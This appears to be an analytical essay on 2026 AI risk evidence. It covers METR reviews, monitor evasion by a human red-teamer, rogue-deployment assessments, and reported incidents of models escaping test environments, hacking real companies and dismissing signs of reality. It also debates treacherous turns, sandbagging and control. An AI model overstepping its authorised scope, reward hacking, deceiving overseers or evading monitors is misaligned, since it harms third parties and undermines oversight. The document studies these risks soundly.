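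Deliberate underperformance is a particular problem in tests of covert ability, and one way to avoid it is to have a person take the model's place. In a progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR concluded that defeating the monitoring would be very hard for current models.

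That supports Anthropic's claim, because current models have to do much of their planning in writing that the monitors can read. The monitors themselves are not strong, and a skilled person could beat them. The protection would weaken if future models could plan equally well without writing the plan down.

### What METR thought of the reports

METR had already examined Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had generally presented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have improved some parts.

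METR was more critical of the August report. Its reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* they describe their review as relatively lightweight. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes their verdict as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low. These positions are compatible, because a rating can be right even if the argument for it has gaps. But the reviewers saw only Anthropic's account of the evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than an investigation of the models would be. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing, and METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

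METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In February, Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" mainly because Opus 4.6 was far from able to do the research. If METR is right, that argument may have become much weaker in about five months.

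### Agents that could start but not last

While Anthropic's reports cover one company, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers four: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assesses whether AI agents used inside these companies between 16 February and 16 March 2026 could set up a *rogue deployment*, meaning agents that keep running without their developer's knowledge or permission.

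According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an outside summary of METR's findings, METR analysed 44 incidents of misalignment. METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. A large deployment would not have survived the developer's active efforts to shut it down.

In this report's terms, opportunity is access, motive is propensity and means is capability. METR found at least some of each, but not enough capability to keep a rogue deployment going against people trying to stop it. The agents were safe in this respect because of their limited capability, and the 44 incidents make it hard to credit their alignment. ARC had reached a similar conclusion about GPT-4 in 2023, but GPT-4 failed much earlier, when it tried to copy itself and gather resources.

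The figures in the summary suggest that the margin was not very wide. Agents scored about 72% on a test of skill at subverting oversight, compared with about 90% for human experts. Monitors caught more than 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. If an agent had to get three actions past such a monitor, and each had an independent 20% chance of going unnoticed, it would succeed less than 1% of the time. If the monitor had a single blind spot that covered all three, the agent would succeed 20% of the time. We can't tell from the catch rate on single actions which estimate is closer to the truth.

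Cheating through reward hacking also makes capability harder to measure. About 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved it. A developer that counted these successes would overestimate what its agents could do honestly, but one that excluded them might underestimate what the agents could do when they ignore the rules, which is the ability that matters in a rogue deployment.

### The summer of 2026

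In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scoring them.

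The news led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found the four break-ins by Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three, each at a different organisation. A later search found the fourth, from January. In each hacking exercise, a model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's machine. Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work.

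| Model | What happened outside the exercise | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abandon the task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Opus 4.7 | Took user data from a real company and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued, in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | Released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Noticed the signs but kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
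| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |

The UK AI Security Institute reported another case on 4 August. During the institute's hacking tests, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

None of this came close to a catastrophe. Anthropic found no sign that its models in the four incidents had worked with other agents, pursued a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. But long, persistent work and an open connection were enough to harm real companies. The first two victims Anthropic contacted had not noticed the break-ins, and the models in the three incidents disclosed in July had needed only basic hacking methods.

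### The boat and the break-in

Reward hacking is much older than large language models. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an AI system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the system learned to score more by circling a lagoon and hitting the same few targets repeatedly. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher than human players.

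Something similar seems to have happened at Hugging Face, where the agents focused on how the test awarded points. But the boat could only affect a game, while the agents in July could reach another company's live systems. The newer systems may be no more prone to chasing a score than the boat was. They do more harm because they have more skill and more ways to act.

The comparison is looser for Anthropic's incidents, where the models were pursuing the task their testers had set. It also leaves out an important difference between old and new systems. The boat had no way to recognise that people wanted it to finish the race. Mythos 5 noted early in its run that releasing the software would be a real and unacceptable attack if the model was on the real internet, but then reasoned its way to dismissing that possibility. Only a fairly capable system can recognise a limit and find reasons to disregard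 it, so these incidents also involve a kind of misalignment that the boat was too simple to have.

Reward hacking during training may make such behaviour more likely. Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real training tasks in which a model could cheat or already had. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese report on the company's findings, the resulting model tried to leave its test environment, attack other systems and alter its own scoring in simulations. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models did so to the same degree.

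A habit of cheating on small tasks can therefore spread to actions that would be much more serious outside a simulation. The experiment used a far higher share of faulty tasks than normal training does, so we can't infer from it how much faulty tasks contributed to the summer's incidents. However, when Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month in April 2026 to review them, it found reward hacking, broken tasks, wrong settings or similar problems in more than 10% of them.

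### Faulty containment or poor alignment?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, left the models connected to the internet, which contradicted what their instructions said. The instructions also did not say which systems were out of bounds. Exercises like these often include realistic details, so the models might reasonably have ignored some signs that a target was real.

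Two months later, Anthropic had largely changed its mind. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. It now described two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps working on a task even when doing so could cause harm.

The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the run and changed what it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same outputs but not the earlier part of the run were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. The model was also more likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic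 told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

Opus 4.7 looks different. It knew the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so clearer instructions might well have prevented that incident.

Anthropic now thinks the internal research model may have stopped its attack by luck, because the model continued in most cases when the company reran parts of the transcript. This weakens Anthropic's cautious suggestion in July that more advanced models might respond more appropriately.

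The British case is hard to blame on faulty containment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so its unauthorised actions did not depend on a connection that nobody knew about. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of that case when it published its August risk report, so the report's reassurance about known misalignment is somewhat less complete.

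Containment still matters a great deal. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Its models were also running without the anti-hacking safeguards that it applies to released models. When it tested these safeguards on the three incidents from July, it found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. But in the Mythos 5 incident, a failure of alignment also weakened containment. A monitor that relied on reading the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor too.

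Either good alignment or good containment could have prevented Anthropic's incidents, so poor alignment and poor containment can both be called causes. But the two explanations lead to different predictions. If containment was the whole problem, a model with permitted internet access and clear limits should behave well. If alignment was part of it, some models will overstep their limits wherever they have access, as Mythos 5 did in Britain.

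A company's explanation of an incident also affects how others respond to it. In a complaint reproduced by Thezvi, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected to a letter in which the company told the US Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration. Anthropic later backed away from this explanation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better. A legislator who accepted the explanation would have had reason to regulate test environments, but much less reason to worry about the models.

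More capable models are not necessarily worse in this respect. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was a simulation. Anthropic could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning, but it has some evidence that more alignment training reduces it. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents with wide access to records and staff, which should provide a check on Anthropic's assessment of its own models.

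Even if the improvement carries over to real systems, wider use or greater skill at hacking could cancel it.

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) describes a release decision of this kind. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope that people had authorised. GPT-3.5 could be unreliable in the same way without doing much harm, as ChaosGPT's two tweets showed. With a model that can work for many hours and break into real systems, OpenAI could no longer count on the model's incompetence to limit the damage.

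## What does the harmless record of weak models show about stronger ones?

The fact that weak models have caused no catastrophe is almost no evidence about whether stronger models will be aligned. How weak models behave in small matters could be much better evidence, but only if a model's behaviour at low stakes predicts its behaviour at high stakes. Researchers disagree sharply about whether it does.

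### What a clean record is worth

Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and then a weak model goes a year without causing a catastrophe. The model could hardly have caused one anyway, so the chance of such a year was 99.99% if alignment is easy and 99.9% if it is hard. (These numbers are invented, like those in the other calculations below.) Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the new probability that alignment is easy:

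(0.5 × 0.9999) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9999 + 0.5 × 0.999) = 50.02%

The quiet year with weak models raised the estimated probability that alignment is easy by about 0.02 percentage points. A strong model could do far more damage, so its chance of a quiet year might be 99% if alignment is easy and only 70% if it is hard. A quiet year with a strong model would then raise the probability of easy alignment from 50% to about 59%. It would take about 385 quiet years with weak models to raise it as much, even if each year were independent evidence, which is unlikely when the models are similar.

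A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence. If the weak model caused one, the probability that alignment is hard would rise from 50% to 91%, because a catastrophe is ten times as likely if alignment is hard. Someone who waits to see whether weak models cause a disaster will therefore learn almost nothing unless one happens.

Mikhail Samin applies the same reasoning in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* (2023). People can already use AI systems to oversee other AI systems without anyone dying, but Samin had predicted that this would work for systems below human level, so it does little to reassure him about systems above it. When both sides expected the evidence, neither has much reason to change its estimate. The forum user bgarfinkel observes that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse, and this may be one reason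 why.

Minor misbehaviour is more informative because a weak model is capable of it. Suppose testers tell an agent not to open a certain file and then give it a reason to look. If agents break such rules in 1% of trials when alignment is easy and 10% when it is hard, the chance of seeing no violations in 50 trials is about 60.5% if alignment is easy and 0.5% if it is hard. A clean result therefore favours easy alignment by about 117 to 1.

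| Observation | Chance if alignment is easy | Chance if alignment is hard | Probability of "easy" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no catastrophe | 99.99% | 99.9% | 50.02% |
| Strong model, no catastrophe | 99% | 70% | 59% |
| No minor rule-breaking in 50 trials | 60.5% | 0.5% | 99% |

The last row assumes that hard alignment would show up in minor behaviour, but a model might follow minor rules and still do something terrible when it has the chance. Suppose that if alignment is hard, there is a 50% chance that a model is like this and breaks minor rules only 1% of the time, as an aligned model does. The chance of 50 clean trials when alignment is hard then rises from 0.5% to about 31%, and the evidence for easy alignment drops from 117 to 1 to about 2 to 1.

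More trials would not help much. If alignment is hard, there is some probability *h* that minor behaviour would show no trace of it. Clean trials can therefore never favour easy alignment by more than 1/*h* to 1. With *h* at 50%, a million clean trials would favour it by only 2 to 1. With *h* at 10%, 50 trials would favour it by about 9 to 1. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about how large *h* is.

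### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known reason to think *h* is large in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI system with aims its developers would reject may realise that they will shut it down or retrain it if it reveals those aims. It therefore cooperates while it is weak, gets better at cooperating as it gets smarter, and acts on its real aims only when it is too strong for anyone to stop. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. If he is right, we should expect behaviour to improve with capability in both aligned and treacherous systems.

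Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) splits the worry into four problems. He wishes AI safety were like car safety, where a crash test gives a fairly good idea of what would happen on the road, and gives these reasons why it isn't:

- A system that seems to have become more honest may have become better at deception. Karnofsky compares it to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while rivals failed drug tests, until investigators found that he had run a sophisticated doping operation.
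- A system may behave well only while people have power over it, like King Lear's daughters, who flattered him until he had given them his kingdom.
- Systems too weak to deceive anyone can teach researchers only so much about deception, as experiments on mice can teach doctors only so much about people.
- Systems far more capable than people may behave in ways that nobody can anticipate. Karnofsky compares preparing for them to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials.

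The King Lear problem is the closest to Bostrom's. Karnofsky's real-life example is Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators caught the company by testing cars on the road and examining the device that switched the controls. Nobody can safely run the equivalent of a road test on an AI system that could overpower humanity, and researchers may not understand the system well enough to find a similar mechanism inside it.

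To carry out a treacherous turn, though, a system has to acquire the wrong aims, understand its position, decide to wait and then avoid giving itself away, possibly for years. Early systems with such aims would probably be bad at this. If a model revealed a hidden goal in 1 use out of 100,000, it would have about a 0.005% chance of getting through a million uses without a slip, so heavy use with close monitoring would almost certainly expose it. Anthropic reasons similarly in its April 2026 assessment, accepting that a model could in principle decide never to risk being caught. But it thinks it very unlikely that Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker model could have done this without earlier failures giving a warning.

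So a model's weakness can make its good behaviour more informative in some ways and less in others. If a model is bad at hiding its aims, its behaviour is fairly reliable evidence of them, even though its failure to cause a disaster shows nothing. But this evidence loses most of its value as models get better at hiding their aims, because a model that reveals them once in 10 million uses has a 90% chance of getting through a million uses without doing so.

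Karnofsky's third problem is smaller than it was in 2022, when he knew of few systems that seemed to deceive their supervisors and wasn't sure that researchers could train one to do so. Researchers have since studied deception in many models, including some that nobody had trained to deceive. The Armstrong example is still a good warning about how to read that work, because developers correct only the deception they catch.

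A model can also become dangerous without waiting or pretending. In *Truth and Advantage*, a response to a draft of Karnofsky's essay, MIRI (the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work) imagines developers who want an AI system never to learn that the Earth is round. As the system gets better at reasoning, it works out the answer from scattered hints, without any plotting, and the developers could prevent this only by crippling its ability to think. If harmful strategies are like this, a weak model's good behaviour could be completely sincere and still disappear in a stronger one. MIRI thinks researchers could see this coming in laboratory examples but would have a harder time preventing it, since the change comes from the same abilities that make the system useful.

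### Before and after an AI could win

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time before an AI system could defeat humanity from the time after. All the experiments that researchers survive take place in the first period. They argue that the first real test of whether a system will leave people in control comes when it has a genuine opportunity to take over, which no laboratory test provides. Engineers' theories about complicated systems often fail when first applied in a new environment. Engineers can usually fix the problem and try again, but here one failure could kill everyone.

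In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares explains why he expects the theories to fail. He thinks AI systems will easily predict what people want, but will care about things that match it only within a narrow range of training and capability. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured desires that, in our ancestors' surroundings, led them to have surviving children. People then became clever enough to invent birth control and ice cream. They still knew what led to children, but their desires no longer reliably led to having them.

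Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no test can fully reproduce a real chance to take over, at least for a system that can tell the difference. Earlier evidence still has some value, because developers can study models that have real opportunities to do limited harm and check whether they behave worse as the stakes rise. The incidents of summer 2026 provided such opportunities by accident. Mythos 5 attacked real systems while arguing to itself that it was in a simulation, which is almost the reverse of the King Lear problem. A model that behaves worse when it believes nothing is at stake would look less safe in tests than in real use. One model's behaviour can't show which pattern will be more common, and a model waiting for a better opportunity would have had no reason to act on the one Mythos 5 had.

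Another reply is that developers may not have to generalize from weak models to much stronger ones in one step. If AI systems of roughly human ability could help align their successors, as Leike proposes, evidence from today's models would only have to carry over to slightly more capable ones. In the comments on Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt defends a similar plan. Vladimir Nesov objects that other fast AI systems would meanwhile be working on dangerous successors. Greenblatt answers that the plan could still succeed if solving alignment takes less work than building an uncontrollable system. Nobody knows whether it does, and even Greenblatt thinks systems of human ability would be quite dangerous if companies ran huge numbers of them at high speed.

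### What GPT-4 understood about human values

Optimists point to GPT-4. Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that it should have made Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at MIRI more hopeful. They had long warned that people would find it hard to specify what they want. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, a man wishes for his mother to get further from the centre of a burning building, and the wish is granted by throwing her out of it. GPT-4 would interpret the wish as a request to get her out alive and unhurt. It usually does what its users mean, and Barnett thinks its judgement of which outcomes are good is close to an average person's. He infers that giving a machine a usable description of human values is easier than MIRI had suggested.

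Barnett says he isn't claiming that GPT-4 cares about those values. Yudkowsky replies that he never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of, and that getting something into an AI's preferences is much harder than getting it into its predictions. Another critic points out that a program could already have phoned a random person to ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this would solve alignment. Barnett's defenders answer that a language model, unlike a stranger on the phone, can be built into the system and follow its reasoning from the inside.

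If both sides expected capable models to understand human values, GPT-4's understanding of them supports neither side. Its conduct is better evidence. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett considers whether GPT-4 only pretends to be ethical. He finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that alignment generalises well, meaning that good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. He is probably right that GPT-4 was not pretending, because a model that needed help with trivial obstacles in ARC's test is unlikely to have kept up an act through millions of conversations. But this argument depends on GPT-4's weakness, so it does not apply to a model that could keep up an act. Barnett accepts that GPT-4 does not show that smarter-than-human systems will be easy to align.

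The commenter VojtaKovarik thinks current models do care about people's preferences in some sense, and that the problem is to make powerful systems care *robustly*. Such systems would need to have no competing aims, behave well in unfamiliar situations, and keep doing so when they pursue their tasks much harder. GPT-4 did poorly in unfamiliar situations, since users could often get a forbidden answer by disguising the request. This was a failure to generalise, but being fooled by a user is different from having a harmful goal.

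### Is AI easy to control?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue more ambitiously in *AI is easy to control* (2023), which Samin quotes at length, that developers have far more control over an AI system than parents have over a child. Developers can read and change every number inside the model, reset its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts those numbers step by step to improve the model's score. If a model were secretly planning to kill someone, Belrose and Pope say, gradient descent would tend to dismantle the part that does the planning and repurpose it to improve performance.

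They also think that human values must be fairly simple, because children learn them within a few years. An AI system could therefore learn morality before it became dangerous, and would then want to help people keep it moral. Each generation of controllable systems could help control the next, up to very high levels of capability. If so, the good behaviour of weak models is important evidence, because this process would start with them.

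Samin answers that gradient descent changes whatever lowers the score, and a harmful goal need not lower it. A capable system with almost any goal could recognise that it has to score well for now, so training would make it better at scoring without correcting the goal. He adds that developers can read the numbers inside a model but don't know what most of them mean. Byrnes gives the example of a person who harbours a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. Belrose replies that the brain's reward system produces people's desires in the first place, and asks why anyone would expect it to erase every secret one.

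The claim that each generation can control the next depends on what "control" means. Greenblatt accepts the argument if each generation can ensure that the next is really aligned. But developers might only be able to get useful work out of a system and prevent it from causing a catastrophe, without aligning it. The approach could then fail at the first generation whose work people cannot check, because all the systems above human level might be deceiving them. Sam Marks, another commenter, thinks there is reasonable hope for the step-by-step approach but wants a concrete plan before anyone treats the danger as negligible.

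Belrose's best defence is that researchers can study these questions. She rejects the idea that training might give a model a nicer character without making it "internalise" its goals. To her, a model has internalised a goal if it keeps pursuing it in new situations, and she thinks researchers already know a fair amount about how such models behave in those situations. Byrnes objects that a system which keeps learning after release may no longer be the one developers tested. Belrose answers that developers can let it learn during the tests too. Her approach makes the dispute easier to investigate than one about what a model "really" wants, but it leaves out the new situation pessimists care about most, in which the model has a real chance to take control and knows it.

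### The continuity argument

Anthropic's continuity argument is a narrower version of the optimistic case. It assumes that the company's earlier models lacked the skill to hide a dangerous goal through heavy use, and that a new model trained in much the same way will resemble them. Greater capability weakens the argument because a more capable model is less like its predecessors, and its own clean record is weaker evidence of safety if it can hide such a goal better.

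Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule of thumb, shows how much the size of a step between models could matter. If we start with no idea of the success rate and then see *n* successes in a row, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten aligned models, the chance that the eleventh is aligned would be 11 in 12, or about 92%. If the next release is as big a jump as three ordinary ones, all three steps have to go well, and the chance falls to 11 in 14, or about 79%.

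That is roughly the adjustment Anthropic made, though without numbers, when it gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview. It still counted the argument as some evidence because the aspects of training most relevant to alignment had stayed similar. This is reasonable, but the rule of succession treats every step as a fresh draw from the same process, and the treacherous turn would break that assumption. If models change their behaviour once they can hide or win, ten successes below that threshold provide very little evidence about the first model above it.

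The record may also be less harmless than the developer thinks. The continuity argument relies on developers noticing warning signs, but when Anthropic made the argument in April, the company did not yet know about the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. The incident does not refute the argument, since nothing suggests that a hidden goal lay behind it, but Anthropic had missed a serious warning sign for months.

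### Evidence that depends less on capability

Better evidence would make *h* smaller by showing what a model would do with abilities and opportunities it doesn't yet have. No available method does this completely.

Some tests make misconduct easy, for example by giving a model access to a forbidden file or a harmful simulated tool, so a weak model can't pass merely because it is incompetent. But the stakes are usually low, and a capable model may recognise the test. Anthropic therefore puts most weight on monitoring how its staff use a model, where there is no test to recognise. However, ordinary office work rarely produces the strange or extreme situations in which a model might behave worst.

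**The model's internals.** Researchers can also look for signs of deception in the computations inside a model. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that Mythos Preview uses to represent being in a test, the model became modestly more willing to go along with harmful instructions and misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is some evidence that the model's good behaviour did not depend only on recognising that it was being tested. However, Anthropic had no direct evidence that the method would reveal a model that behaved well only in tests, and it did not use the method in its most realistic tests. Karnofsky says that a system could conceivably arrange its own internals to mislead researchers, though this seems much harder than misleading them with words.

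Karnofsky called for more deliberately misaligned models in 2022, because researchers can only learn whether their methods detect misalignment by trying them on models they know to be misaligned. In one of Anthropic's exercises, an automated audit found the planted behaviour in 7 of 10 models without human help. One of the three behaviours it missed was secretly holding back on research, which testers could have mistaken for a lack of ability. In another exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to undermine the company and raised no false alarm about two harmless ones.

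In the most recent exercise, the audit missed a model that put flaws into code under conditions the audit did not create, though Anthropic's monitoring detected the harmful behaviour when it occurred. Results like these show which failures a method can catch in models that researchers know how to make. But misalignment that arises by accident may look different, and many of the test models were much weaker than the ones developers now need to assess.

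If developers release models in small increments and run the same tests each time, they can see whether misconduct becomes more common or harder to detect. A steady trend over ten models is better evidence about the eleventh than one model's score. The results so far are mixed. Mythos Preview scored well in audits, but an early version did worse in a test where an outside partner made it appear that the model had already begun sabotaging research. It was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. Another outside group, Andon Labs, told models to maximise profits in a simulated business, and the early version was much more aggressive than two older Claude models.

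A trend also can't reveal a threshold that no model has yet crossed. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Belrose argues that a pause would make alignment research worse by restricting researchers to models like GPT-4 or weaker. She is one of the most optimistic writers on alignment, yet she assumes here that weak models can teach researchers only part of what they need to know. Developers can extend the trend only by building the next model, so they have to take some of the risk to measure it. Small steps limit how much risk they take at once, if they stop to study each model before training the next.
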